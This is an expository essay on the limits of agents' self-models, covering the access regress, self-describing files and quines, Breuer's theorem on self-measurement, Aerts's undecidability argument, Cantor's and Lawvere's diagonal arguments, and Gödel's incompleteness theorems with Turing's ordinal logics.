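# Self-modelling agents and the regress of self-description

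## How describing oneself starts a regress

A self-model is an agent's representation of itself. A person's idea of their own character is one, and so is a file in which a robot's software keeps the robot's measurements and a copy of its own program. Researchers in logic, the theory of computation and the philosophy of mind have studied how complete a self-model can be, and the same difficulty arises in all three fields. An agent has to access its self-model to use it, so a complete self-model has to describe that access too. But adding the description changes the agent, and the changed agent seems to need a new description, which changes it again. This series is the access regress. Some versions of it limit what an agent can know about itself. Others disappear when the description is built in the right way.

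Suppose an agent has a 1,000-line program and no self-model. Its engineer adds a file containing the program's text and a 20-line routine, the reader, that opens the file and passes its contents to the rest of the program. The file counts as part of the agent because the agent carries it, so the new agent has 1,000 + 20 + 1,000 = 2,020 lines. The file contains the original 1,000 but lacks the other 1,020, which make up the reader and the file itself. The engineer then replaces the file with the full text of the new agent. The agent now has 1,000 + 20 + 2,020 = 3,040 lines, so the 2,020-line file again lacks 1,020.

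After *n* rounds the agent has 1,000 + 1,020*n* lines, and the file is always 1,020 lines short. After a hundred rounds, that is about 1% of the agent's 103,000 lines. The location of the error does change. After one round, the file leaves out the reader. After two rounds, it includes the reader's 20 lines word for word, so the reader no longer accounts for any of the shortfall. All the missing lines are now in the file's description of itself, which shows a 1,000-line file when the actual file has 2,020 lines.

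For the file to be exact, its length *L* would have to equal the length of the whole agent, which is *L* + 1,020. No finite number satisfies that equation. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the file spells out the agent line for line. If the engineer had a notation that described any text in half as many lines, *L* would have to equal half of (*L* + 1,020). The solution is *L* = 1,020, in an agent of 2,040 lines. Length would then no longer rule out an exact file, though this doesn't show that a correct file of that length exists.

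### Code, state and fixed points

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. The standard mathematical version is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as a theoretical machine with a finite number of internal configurations. Alan Turing introduced the idea in his 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers*. He called everything that varies during a run the "complete configuration", which consists of the position of the scanned square, all the symbols on the tape and the machine's current internal configuration.

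An agent's code is the fixed program it runs, and its state is everything that changes as the program runs, though textbooks often use "state" for the internal configuration alone. The state can be far larger than the code, since a machine with a handful of instructions may fill a tape with millions of symbols.

A program's text is a string of symbols, which can be turned into one whole number, the program's code number, by giving each symbol a three-digit number and writing these in a row. The logician Kurt Gödel had used this device for formulas and proofs. The essential requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, is that the coding follow a purely mechanical routine. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a website on Turing's life and work, Gödel encoded theorems about numbers as numbers, and Turing then did the same for operations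 on numbers. A program that accepts numbers as input can therefore accept programs, including itself, as input.

A simulating program takes the code number of another program, works out step by step what that program would do, and stores that program's state as data within its own state.

A formal theory, the logician's counterpart to a program, consists of an exactly specified language, a list of axioms, and rules of inference explicit enough for a machine to check whether a text is a proof. Most such theories have a limited subject, such as Euclidean geometry, number theory or group theory (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, 2021). Because formulas and proofs have code numbers too, a statement of number theory can also be a statement about what the theory itself proves. Gödel used this to prove that any consistent theory containing a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither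 prove nor refute (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*).

A fixed point is an object that an operation leaves unchanged. In the engineer's two equations, halving a number and adding 510 has the fixed point 1,020, while adding 1,020 has no fixed point because it changes every number. For self-models, the relevant operation is installing a description in the agent and then describing the agent that results. A fixed point of that operation is a description that is still correct once the agent holds it.

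A transformation can leave a program's text unchanged, or only its behaviour. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) state a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene in terms of behaviour: for every computable way of transforming programs, some program gives the same outputs as its transformed version, though the two texts may look completely different.

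### Three demands on a self-model

People who say that no agent can fully describe itself may have any of three demands in mind, and they often run them together.

One requirement is containment, which means that the description must include itself. The engineer's file does not meet this requirement at any round. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning in agents that are part of their environment, lists the closely related problem that such agents must rely on models that fit inside the environment they model.

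Another is coverage of access, which means the description has to include the process that reads it. In the example this took only 20 lines, because the reader was a separate routine that stayed the same from round to round. It looks much harder for a mind, which has no separate routine to do the reading. Szangolies, using a distinction from the philosopher Kenneth Williford, describes two regresses that arise there. If an inner picture is useful only to an inner viewer, and that viewer needs another inner picture to work, then explaining the mind requires an endless series of viewers. Letting the representation be its own viewer stops this regress, but the representation then has to represent all of its representational properties, including the property of representing itself, which starts the second regress. So a theory that avoids the access problem can run into the containment problem.

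The description must also stay correct while the agent reads it. This is harder for state than for code. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a system made up of a working body and a description of that body, any new function has to be added to both, which is laborious, but code changes only when somebody edits it, whereas state changes at every step. Suppose the 20-line reader keeps a counter of the line it has reached, and the file contains the sentence "the counter stands at 0". That sentence is false by the time the agent reads it. If line 812 says "the counter stands at 812", the sentence is true when the agent reads it but false again on line 813, so it is a fixed point for only one variable at one instant. It is a much bigger question whether a fixed point could cover the whole state, including the memory into which the reader loads each line.

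### Two published versions of the argument

Rob Bensinger briefly stated the regress in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a 2013 LessWrong post about how a reasoner could treat its own computations as processes in the physical world. His running example is Cai, an imaginary agent that sees a sequence of colours and tries to predict the next one. Cai supposes that it is a black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, where tiles change according to local rules. But a single black tile can't do Cai's reasoning, so either Cai's computations happen outside the grid or Cai's world is far more complex than Cai thinks.

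Bensinger adds in a footnote that this failure shouldn't surprise anyone. "An agent cannot explicitly represent itself in its totality," he writes, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on forever. The post's main argument doesn't depend on this point. He then says that agents usually have to compress their picture of the environment too.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) states a similar idea as a proposition. The paper collects theorems about what AI systems cannot do and adds some new ones, including one about self-awareness. It defines an agent as aware of something if the agent observes that thing and models it predictively. It then assumes that agents have limited computational resources and that every process uses at least some fixed positive amount of them. It also assumes that information takes time to travel, that awareness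 of a process can lag behind the process only by a limited time, and that the relations of awareness form a graph, with an arrow from each aware process to the process it is aware of.

The proposition is that "the process cannot be aware of itself." The proof starts from the assumption that a process is aware of itself. Its awareness is then part of the process, so it must also be aware of that awareness, and so on without end. It would have to produce infinitely many results from finite resources. The argument depends on each process using at least some fixed positive amount of resources. Otherwise, each layer might use half as much as the one before, and infinitely many layers could fit within a finite total. With total resources *B* and a minimum of *c* per process, an agent can run at most *B*/*c* processes.

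The weak step comes earlier, in the move from being aware of a process to being aware of every part of it. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves hold that awareness involves a model simpler than the process it models, and a simpler model leaves things out. If a process can leave its own awareness out of its model of itself, the regress never starts, and the proposition holds only for awareness that omits nothing.

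Brcic and Yampolskiy use the proposition to derive a theorem that every agent has internal processes of which it is unaware. If some process in the graph has no arrow pointing to it, the theorem follows immediately. Otherwise, they treat a connected piece of the graph as one larger process and apply the proposition to that. In a finite graph where every process has an arrow pointing to it, following the arrows backwards must eventually lead to a cycle. The second half of the proof is therefore about agents whose awareness runs in cycles, and they leave open whether such cycles can exist. Without cycles, the theorem follows from the first half alone, and the proposition is needed only to rule out a process with an arrow to itself. They call the result a proof sketch, which seems about right.

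### The dispute over Bensinger's footnote

One reader of Bensinger's post answered that the footnote was "obviously false". An agent's model can include an exact description of the agent by using a quine, a program that outputs its own complete text without reading it from outside. Quines exist, so an argument that no finite thing can hold a full description of itself must contain a mistake.

Another commenter replied that a quine yields only source code, not the contents of the machine's registers and main memory or the voltages in its circuits. The first commenter answered that every description stops at some level, and that by this standard a self-model would be inadequate until it reached quarks and leptons. They asked why a description should go deeper than a level that is already well understood.

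The reply was that the answers to some ordinary questions are in the state. For example, reading the code that defines artificial neurons and the learning rule probably isn't enough to find out why a neural network misclassified a picture. One has to look at the network that the rule produced, which is stored in memory. An agent could study a snapshot of its memory, but the snapshot would show a past version of itself. The commenter granted that the difference wouldn't matter for most purposes.

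Others countered that a running program can often inspect its own data, and that in the programming language Python an object's methods routinely receive the object itself. One person accepted this but replied that an agent may be able to look up any particular fact about itself when it needs to and still be unable to represent all the facts at once. Someone else suggested that a program on dedicated, fully predictable hardware could recover its entire past state by simulating itself from the start. When asked, this commenter conceded that the method works only if the program takes no input from its environment.

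The footnote is hard to dispute on another reading given in the thread. A map cannot have a region that depicts the entire map in perfect detail, because that region would need a smaller region doing the same. An agent could build a perfect replica of itself outside its body without starting a regress, but the replica would be more like a cheat sheet than a belief. Yet the commenter who distinguished looking up from representing also allowed that there might be a fixed point of "represent", some way for an agent to represent everything about itself, including the representation itself. That commenter did not construct one, and doubted that an agent with limited resources should bother to look for one.

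Much of the disagreement is over what "totality" means. If it means the agent's code, the quine is a counterexample to the footnote. If it means the code and present state together, a quine alone doesn't settle the question. The picture of maps within maps doesn't settle it either, because it assumes a description drawn to scale.

### Harmless and harmful series

Even where the series is infinite, that may not be an objection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* (2022), Ross Cameron defines a regress as a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member leads to the next. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic generate one. Every natural number has a successor, and the successor is always a new number, so there are infinitely many. Few people object to this. Sets provide another example. Any object can be the only member of a set, that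 set can be the only member of another set, and so on. Each set depends on the one before it, and the first set depends on the original object, which was there already.

A regress looks worse when each item depends on the next. In Cameron's example, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has a bag of sugar, nobody is a bag short, and the sugar has apparently come from nowhere. Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. According to Cameron, Ricki Bliss would say that each item in such a chain is perfectly well explained by the next, but that this leaves unexplained why the chain contains anything at all.

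There is less room for argument about computations. Suppose an agent's routine for writing its self-model begins by calling itself to produce the self-model that belongs inside, and writes nothing until that call finishes. Each call begins the same way, so no call finishes and the agent never writes a first line. A second agent stores the sentence "I hold a self-model" and a rule that lets it derive, from any sentence it holds, that it holds that sentence. Infinitely many sentences follow, but this agent can stop after three, and the first was complete before it derived the second.

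An infinite series can also be objectionable because it needs more time or resources than there are. Cameron's example is a series of events, each with an earlier cause, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that past time is finite. Brcic and Yampolskiy make this kind of argument about an endless stack of processes that must run on limited resources. Their argument applies to an agent that must run every layer of awareness, but not to one that works out a further layer only when a question requires it.

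The engineer's series of agents is harmless in itself, because each version is a finite text and she can finish the second without having started the third. The problem arises if she wants the file to be exact and writes it by copying, because she would have to finish the file before she could copy it into itself.

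## Why a part cannot record the whole state of the system it belongs to

At the end of the nineteenth century, the American philosopher Josiah Royce described an older, geometric version of the engineer's copying problem. In his essay *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, he imagined levelling a piece of ground in England and drawing on it a perfect map of the country, in which every detail, natural or artificial, has its own counterpart. The map is itself one of those details, so it must contain a map of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end.

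Suppose the land is 1 km wide and the scale is 1:10. The first map is 100 m wide, the map on it is 10 m wide, and the next four are 1 m, 10 cm, 1 cm and 1 mm wide. On perfectly continuous ground, the maps would keep shrinking towards a single point, and a surveyor could work out where it is. If the first map begins 450 m from the western edge of the land, a place *x* metres from that edge appears on the map at 450 + *x*/10 metres. The two are equal when *x* is 500, so a place 500 m from the edge lies exactly on its own image and is a fixed point of the mapping. The north-south position works the same way. Real ground is made of atoms, so the maps could not keep shrinking forever. The thirteenth would be about as wide as an atom, and the map-maker would have nothing fine enough to draw with long before that.

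Royce granted that nobody could make such a map. He was arguing against the philosopher F. H. Bradley, who dismissed space and time as mere appearance because he thought endless structure of this kind was self-contradictory. Royce replied that the whole infinite series follows from one short and intelligible plan, to draw an exact map of England within England. Nobody has to draw the maps one after another, because if a perfect map exists, all the maps inside it exist at the same time.

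Royce linked this to the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection as one whose members can be paired one to one with the members of just a part of it. For example, the whole numbers can be paired with the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6. Dedekind's own example was the world of his thoughts. He paired each thought with the thought that it can be an object of thought. Some things he could think about, such as his own ego, are not partners of anything, so the partners make up only part of the collection. Royce concluded that the self, if it is anything final, is a system that represents itself in this sense "in its complete expression", though not in our mental life from instant to instant.

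The argument makes a fair case that perfect self-representation is consistent for something infinite. But by the same definition, a finite system cannot be matched one-to-one with a part of itself, so the argument does not apply to an agent with finite memory.

### Counting states and records

Suppose an agent stores its self-model in an 8-bit record and has 4 other bits of state. Its 12 bits allow 2¹² = 4,096 possible states, but the record can take only 2⁸ = 256 values. Since 4,096 divided by 256 is 16, at least one record value must correspond to 16 or more different states. Enlarging the record doesn't help as long as any bits remain outside it. With a 1,000-bit record and 4 bits outside, the figure is still 16.

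Compression cannot make an 8-bit record identify all 4,096 states exactly. It can only record some states more precisely at the expense of others. If the agent spends half its time in one state, it can reserve one value of the record for that state and always identify it exactly. The remaining 255 values then have to cover 4,095 states, so at least one of them covers 17 or more. Variable-length records do a little better, but there are only 511 strings of 8 bits or fewer, counting the empty one. An agent can also give up exactness and use each value for a group of similar states, which is often all it needs.

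The agent can have a different record for each of its possible states if few enough states can occur. For example, if the 4 outside bits always copy the first 4 bits of the record, the agent has only 256 possible states, and each has its own record. Good compression uses such restrictions, or weaker regularities that make some states much more likely than others.

The counting argument also rules out the notation imagined earlier for the engineer's file, one that could describe any text in half as many lines. There are far fewer short texts than long ones, so no notation can do that for every text. But the engineer only needs to describe one text, and programs are repetitive. The argument limits a record that has to fit whichever of many states the agent is in, so it doesn't prevent an agent from carrying a correct description of one fixed thing, such as its code.

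*Embedded Agency* explains the problem in terms of size. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it, but an agent that is part of its environment would have to include itself in the model, in every detail, and that self-model would take up as much room as the agent does. Demski and Garrabrant's slogan for this is that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". They are mainly concerned with the consequences for Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent starts with a list of ways the world might be and strikes out those that its observations contradict. An agent can't make that list if it can't store even one exact description of the world.

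They add that an agent smaller than the world might still have the right model of it, because it might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Such an agent would have compressed the whole universe, itself included, into a short description. This seems right, but the agent would have only a method for computing the universe's present state, and the computation may take more time and memory than it has. The counting argument also still applies. Under deterministic laws, two different present states must have come from two different initial conditions, so a short description of the initial conditions can exist for only a small share of the states the world might now be in.

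### Measurement from inside

This kind of counting works only for a finite number of states. Physics usually describes systems with continuous quantities, where a part may have as many states as the whole, as on Royce's ideal map. Thomas Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that even then, no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or partly by chance.

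The observer can be any physical apparatus whose state carries information. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (Mayburov, 2012) gives the example of an atom whose electron shells register an incoming signal. In a measurement from inside, the apparatus is part of the system it measures. The restriction map takes a state of the whole system and returns the state of the apparatus within it. The inference map takes a reading, which is the state of the apparatus after the measurement, and returns the state or states of the whole system that the reading indicates. The measurement of a state is exact if some reading indicates that state and no other.

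Breuer's proof uses two assumptions. The first, proper inclusion, is that the system contains something besides the apparatus, so that in at least two states of the whole system the apparatus is in the same state and only the rest differs. The second, the consistency condition, is that if a reading indicates that the whole system is now in a certain state, the apparatus must show that same reading in that state. For example, a pointer standing at 3 cannot correctly indicate that the system, pointer included, is in a state where the pointer stands at 5.

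Proper inclusion guarantees that the whole has two different states, *s* and *t*, in which the apparatus has the same reading, *a*. Suppose the apparatus could measure both exactly. Some reading would then indicate *s* alone, and by the consistency condition that reading would have to be the apparatus part of *s*, which is *a*. Likewise, the reading that indicates *t* alone would have to be *a*. But one reading can't indicate both *s* alone and *t* alone, so the apparatus cannot measure both states exactly. In the 12-bit agent, any two different states with the same 8 bits of record form such a pair.

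The theorem relies mostly on proper inclusion, meaning that the part leaves out something in the whole system. The consistency condition also matters, because without it an infinite part could encode the whole state. Suppose the record and the rest of the system are both endless strings of bits. A routine could rewrite the record by alternating bits from the old record with bits from the rest of the system, taking each string in order. The new record would then contain the entire earlier state of the system.

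The theorem doesn't rule out accurate records of past states, because it concerns only present ones. A pointer that reads 3 now can correctly indicate that it read 5 a minute ago. The consistency condition therefore doesn't restrict readings about the past, and the proof fails without that condition. The counting argument still applies to a finite agent's records of its past, since 256 possible records cannot distinguish 4,096 earlier states any better than 4,096 present ones.

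An agent can record its own state much better if it starts from a known condition. Suppose the 12-bit agent begins with a blank record, eight zeros, while its outside bits are 1011. A routine copies the outside bits into the last four places of the record, which becomes 00001011. Anyone who knows the routine can now infer both the earlier state, a blank record with 1011 outside, and the present state, 00001011 with 1011 outside. The second inference works because the routine has left the agent in the one state, of the 16 with this record, where the outside bits match their copy. It is therefore not a counterexample to Breuer's theorem. If a fault then flips one of the outside bits, the record stays the same and is now wrong.

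So an agent can have a complete and true record of its present state, but not one that would have reflected every possible difference in that state. Similarly, even if a perfect map of England existed, someone who could look only at the map couldn't tell whether a farmer had moved a hedge since it was made.

The difference between past and future also appears in *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026), which models observers as collections of classical particles with positions and momenta. An observer learns about another object through an interaction that leaves the observer's record correlated with the object. The limits on this learning differ in kind from Breuer's because they come from which interactions are permitted and how much is fixed about the observer's starting state. They are more severe for predicting an object's state than for working out what it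 was. If the measurement must also be repeatable, giving the same result when the observer performs it again, a limit remains even for an observer whose record is its own complete state.

Gonda and colleagues say that a record isn't enough by itself. To infer anything from it, the observer must also know what interaction took place and what starting states were possible. They treat this knowledge as background information that need not be in the record. The 12-bit agent relied on the same kind of background information when it assumed that the routine had worked.

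Breuer studied the consequences for quantum mechanics, where a measurement normally leaves the apparatus correlated with the object it measures. In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), he argued that an apparatus cannot determine whether the joint system of itself and the object still has interference terms, the part of a quantum state that distinguishes a superposition from an ordinary mixture of possibilities. The apparatus may systematically mistake one for the other.

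### A property the observer cannot test in itself

In these results, the observer fails because its record leaves something out. *Embedded Agency* describes a failure that a larger record would not fix. Suppose someone wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route, so any map will be wrong. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Sven Aerts, 2005) uses a diagonal argument, the type of proof that Cantor and Gödel used, to look for a similar failure in self-observation.

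Aerts's observer interacts with a system and then indicates "yes" or "no". The answer depends on the system's state and on the observer's state before the interaction, which determines what it tests for. An observer in a given state is perfect for a property if its answer is correct whatever state the system is in. This requirement excludes an instrument stuck on "yes", which might be right half the time without observing anything. Aerts restricts the argument to what he calls classical properties, which a system either definitely has or definitely lacks. He also assumes that for every state in which the observer tests for such a property, the observer has another state that gives the opposite answers.

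The observer then examines itself to see whether it is a perfect observer of some property *a*. In the state with the opposite answers, it is not a perfect observer of *a*, so the correct answer is "no". But Aerts argues that a correct "no" is a perfect observation, so the answer should have been "yes". He concludes that an observer cannot perfectly observe its own perfection. Since he identifies a state with the set of properties that a thing definitely has in that state, it follows that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

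I'd put the weak point at the words "a correct 'no' is a perfect observation".

The proof seems to move from a correct answer about one's own reliability to reliability about *a*, but the first does not imply the second. A thermometer that correctly displays a fault warning is still a bad thermometer.

Let D be the property of answering "no" when examining oneself. Suppose an observer has a state in which it tests correctly for D across all its own states, including that one. If it examines itself in that state and answers "yes", it lacks D, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", it has D, so the answer is wrong again. The observer therefore has no such state.

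This version doesn't rely on a state with opposite answers or on anything outside the observer, so extra memory would make no difference. It also identifies a particular question that the observer gets wrong, whereas Breuer's proof identifies a pair of states that the observer cannot tell apart. However, it requires the observer to answer every time, an assumption Aerts justifies on the ground that an undefined outcome cannot express a scientific value. An observer that may decline to answer can avoid the mistake.

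Any fact about D is available to some other observer. Aerts accepts that a second observer could establish whether the first is perfect. The second observer then faces the same question about itself, which starts a regress of observers. Aerts compares this to proving a formal theory consistent by using a stronger theory that cannot prove its own consistency. He also accepts that real observers can make many kinds of observation correctly with high probability.

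### Looking up the parts one at a time

In the dispute over Bensinger's footnote, one commenter suggested that an agent might be able to look up any particular fact about itself but not represent all the facts at once. If so, the limits on records may not matter much in practice. The 12-bit agent can set aside one bit of its record, copy the first outside bit into it, use the value, then overwrite that value with the second outside bit. After four steps it has consulted every outside bit without holding more than one at a time. Breuer's theorem is compatible with this, because it limits what the reading at a single moment can distinguish.

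However, the results of such lookups, taken together, don't always describe a state the system was in. Suppose two bits always differ and both flip at every step, so the pair alternates between 01 and 10. The agent reads the first bit while the pair is 01 and gets 0. By the time it reads the second bit, the pair is 10, and it gets 0 again. Both readings were correct, but together they give 00, a state the pair is never in.

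An agent cannot hold everything else still while it reads the system's state, because reading is a physical process. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, points out that an observer inside a system has to interact with what it inspects, which alters both. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves work through a case of this in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024). An observer made of classical particles tries to find the initial position of an object, but the unknown initial momentum of one of its own particles disturbs the result. To measure that momentum and correct for it, the observer has to use another of its particles, whose own unknown momentum disturbs the first particle's position, so the uncertainty only moves from one part of the observer to another.

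That result assumes that an observer has direct access to only some of its own variables, such as the positions of its particles. Digital memory is less restricted, because a computer can copy a bit without changing it. The remaining difficulty is the part of the state that the lookup itself changes. Suppose the 12-bit agent wants to record whether its bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. It goes through the other bits one at a time, clears its working space to zeros, and writes the answer in a single bit, 1 for odd and 0 for even. If the other 11 bits contain an odd number of ones, neither answer is correct, because writing 1 makes the total even and writing 0 leaves it odd.

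The agent can fix this by using two bits for the answer, 01 for odd and 10 for even. Either answer adds exactly one 1 to the total, so the agent can allow for it before writing and always answer correctly.

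## What the diagonal arguments of Cantor and Gödel show

A diagonal argument starts from a list and builds an item that differs from every item on it. Georg Cantor published the best-known example in 1891, and Gödel's theorems of 1931 rest on the same construction. These proofs establish something narrower than the claim people often cite them for, that nothing can fully describe itself. A small table can show most of what they establish.

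Suppose each of four agents has a model of all four agents, including itself. Question *k* is whether agent *k* will press a button, and row *n* lists the answers from agent *n*'s model.

| | Agent 1? | Agent 2? | Agent 3? | Agent 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 4 | no | no | yes | **no** |

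The diagonal, in bold, contains each model's answer about its own agent: yes, yes, no, no. Reversing these gives the new row no, no, yes, yes. This row differs from row 1 in the first place, from row 2 in the second, and so on, which means it isn't in the table. If every agent looks up its own model's answer and does the opposite, the new row gives the correct answers. Each model is then wrong about its own agent, although model 4 is right about the other three.

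An engineer could build a fifth agent whose model contains the missing row, but the table then needs a fifth question, about the new agent. If the fifth model's answer is "yes", the diagonal becomes yes, yes, no, no, yes, and the reversed row is no, no, yes, yes, no. The reversed row matches row 5 on the first four questions and differs on the fifth. As with the engineer's file, the correction moves the error to the newest part.

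Counting alone shows that both tables are incomplete. Four yes/no answers can be combined in 16 ways, so the first table lacks 12 rows. Five answers can be combined in 32 ways, so the enlarged table lacks 27. But the diagonal argument identifies a particular missing row and also works when the table is infinite.

That general result is Cantor's theorem. For any collection *A*, no table with one row for each member of *A* contains every possible assignment of yes or no to the members. In other words, a collection always has more subsets than members. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* reprints a translation of Cantor's proof, which uses the numbers from 0 to 1 as its example. Cantor supposed that a function φ(*x*, *z*) produced every possible row, one for each value of *z*. He then chose a function *g*(*x*) that differs from φ(*x*,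 *x*) for every *x*.

Yanofsky points out that the altered answers don't have to lie on the diagonal, so long as every row has one. Reversing model 1's answer about agent 2, model 2's about agent 3, model 3's about agent 4 and model 4's about agent 1 gives yes, yes, yes, no. This sequence is also missing from the table, and constructing it doesn't use any model's answer about its own agent. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role in these proofs, and leaves the question open. At least in this table it isn't essential, because no model predicts all four agents correctly even when each agent does the opposite of what a neighbour's model predicts.

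### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere used category theory, an abstract language for mathematical structures, to show that Cantor's proof, Gödel's and several others follow the same pattern. Yanofsky restates the result using ordinary sets and functions.

Suppose a table has one row and one column for each member of a set *A*, and the entry *f*(*n*, *k*) in row *n* and column *k* belongs to a set *Y*. The theorem is that if every function from *A* to *Y* appears as a row, then every map from *Y* to itself has a fixed point.

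To prove it, take any map α from *Y* to itself and apply it to each entry on the diagonal, which gives the function *g*(*k*) = α(*f*(*k*, *k*)). By assumption, *g* is one of the rows, say row *t*, so *g*(*k*) = *f*(*t*, *k*) for every *k*. When *k* is *t*, this becomes

*f*(*t*, *t*) = *g*(*t*) = α(*f*(*t*, *t*)).

So α leaves the entry *f*(*t*, *t*) unchanged, which makes it a fixed point.

Cantor's theorem follows from the contrapositive of the same result. The map that swaps yes and no has no fixed point, so a table of yes/no answers can't contain every possible row. The same is true for any *Y* with at least two members, because some map sends each member to a different one. A table can therefore contain every possible row only in trivial cases.

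The theorem is still useful for finding fixed points, because the proof only requires the row *g* to be in the table. A table of the functions that computer programs can compute leaves out most functions, but if a program can compute α, *g* may well be in the table. Kleene's recursion theorem comes from a table of this kind.

### A theory's description of its own theorems

Gödel needed a fixed point among sentences. A formula with a blank, such as "*x* is even", becomes a sentence when a number fills the blank. Filling the blank in formula number *n* with *n* itself produces a sentence, and diag(*n*) is the code number of that sentence. If "*x* is even" has code number 57, then diag(57) is the code number of "57 is even".

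Let *P* be any property of numbers that the theory's language can express. Let *B*(*x*) be the formula "diag(*x*) has property *P*", let *k* be its code number, and let *D* be the sentence *B*(*k*), which is "diag(*k*) has property *P*". Putting *k* into the blank in *B* gives *D*, so diag(*k*) is, by definition, the code number of *D*. *D* is therefore true exactly when its own code number has property *P*. The diagonal lemma states that a theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove this equivalence.

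The engineer's file failed because it had to contain its own full text. *D* contains *k* and a rule for calculating its own code number from *k*. It does not contain the code number itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that under the usual codings it could not. Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, add that the formula is complete before anyone puts its code number into the blank, so the construction never relies on a sentence that doesn't exist yet.

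Logicians often describe *D* as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property *P*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this literally, since the lemma shows only that two sentences have the same truth value, and sentences with different meanings can share a truth value.

A machine can check the proofs of a formal theory, so arithmetic can express the relation "*y* is the code number of a proof of sentence number *x*". The theory's provability formula, Prov(*x*), means that such a *y* exists. This formula is a rather good description of the theory's own theorems, because it is finite and written in the theory's own language. Also, whenever the theory proves a sentence, it can prove that the sentence is provable.

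Applying the diagonal lemma to "is not provable" yields a sentence *G* that is true exactly when the theory does not prove it. If the theory proved *G*, it could also prove that *G* is provable. This is equivalent to the negation of *G*, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore doesn't prove *G*, so *G* is true.

The theory can't prove the negation of *G* either, provided that whenever it proves that a number with some mechanically checkable property exists, such a number does exist. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that the theory can neither prove nor disprove as long as it is consistent. The existence of such a sentence is the first incompleteness theorem.

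The theorem has three conditions: a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise the axioms, the theory must be consistent, and it must contain some basic arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. A theory that fails any one of these can be complete. The set of all true statements of arithmetic is complete, but as Luo and Xu note, no program can list it. The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone is complete. So is Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, even though it includes multiplication, because it cannot define the whole numbers. An inconsistent theory is also complete, because it proves every statement.

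The second incompleteness theorem concerns Con, the statement that the theory is consistent, which logicians usually write as "0 = 1 is not provable". The argument about *G* can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves that if Con, then *G*. If it also proved Con, it would prove *G*, which no consistent theory of this kind can do. So if the theory is consistent, it can't prove Con. It also can't prove any particular sentence unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that even one is unprovable would amount to a proof of consistency.

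Gödel's second incompleteness theorem depends on how the description of a theory's theorems is written. Rosser used a modified provability formula that counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. In a consistent theory, this formula picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one. Yet the theory can prove the statement of its own consistency written with Rosser's formula. So the ordinary formula picks out every theorem, but the theory cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not one of them.

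### Adding consistency statements

Someone who trusts a theory *T* has a good reason to accept Con(*T*) and can add it as an axiom. The new theory, *T*₁, proves that *T* is consistent. But Con(*T*) is about proofs from the axioms of *T*, and *T*₁ has one more axiom, so it needs a new provability formula. That formula gives a new consistency statement, Con(*T*₁), which *T*₁ can't prove. Adding Con(*T*₁) as an axiom produces *T*₂, and so on.

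This series is the closest formal counterpart of the access regress. Each step adds to the theory a statement about the theory's description of itself, which produces a new theory that needs its own description. The engineer's file was wrong about the agent at every round, but each theory in the series has a correct description of its own theorems and proves more than the one before.

For this to work, *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) requires that *T* prove no false statement that a number with a checkable property exists. Consistency isn't enough. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, gives a theory that is consistent by the second incompleteness theorem. But adding this theory's own consistency statement makes it inconsistent, because that statement implies that Peano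 arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the axiom.

Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), continued such series beyond all their finite stages. He started with a logic *L* and its extensions *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, then defined *L*ω as the logic that proves everything provable at any finite stage. Ordinals number the positions in a sequence that may continue after infinitely many steps, and ω is the first infinite ordinal. *L*ω has a consistency statement it can't prove, and adding that statement as an axiom gives stage ω + 1.

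The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines an ordinal logic as a uniform, effective method of assigning a logic to each effective representation of an ordinal, and states that Turing introduced the idea to overcome incompleteness. In the version Turing worked out in detail, each new stage adds the axiom "if *F* is provable, then *F*" for every formula *F*. This includes consistency, as the case where *F* is 0 = 1. (Löb's theorem settles when a theory can prove such an axiom about itself.)

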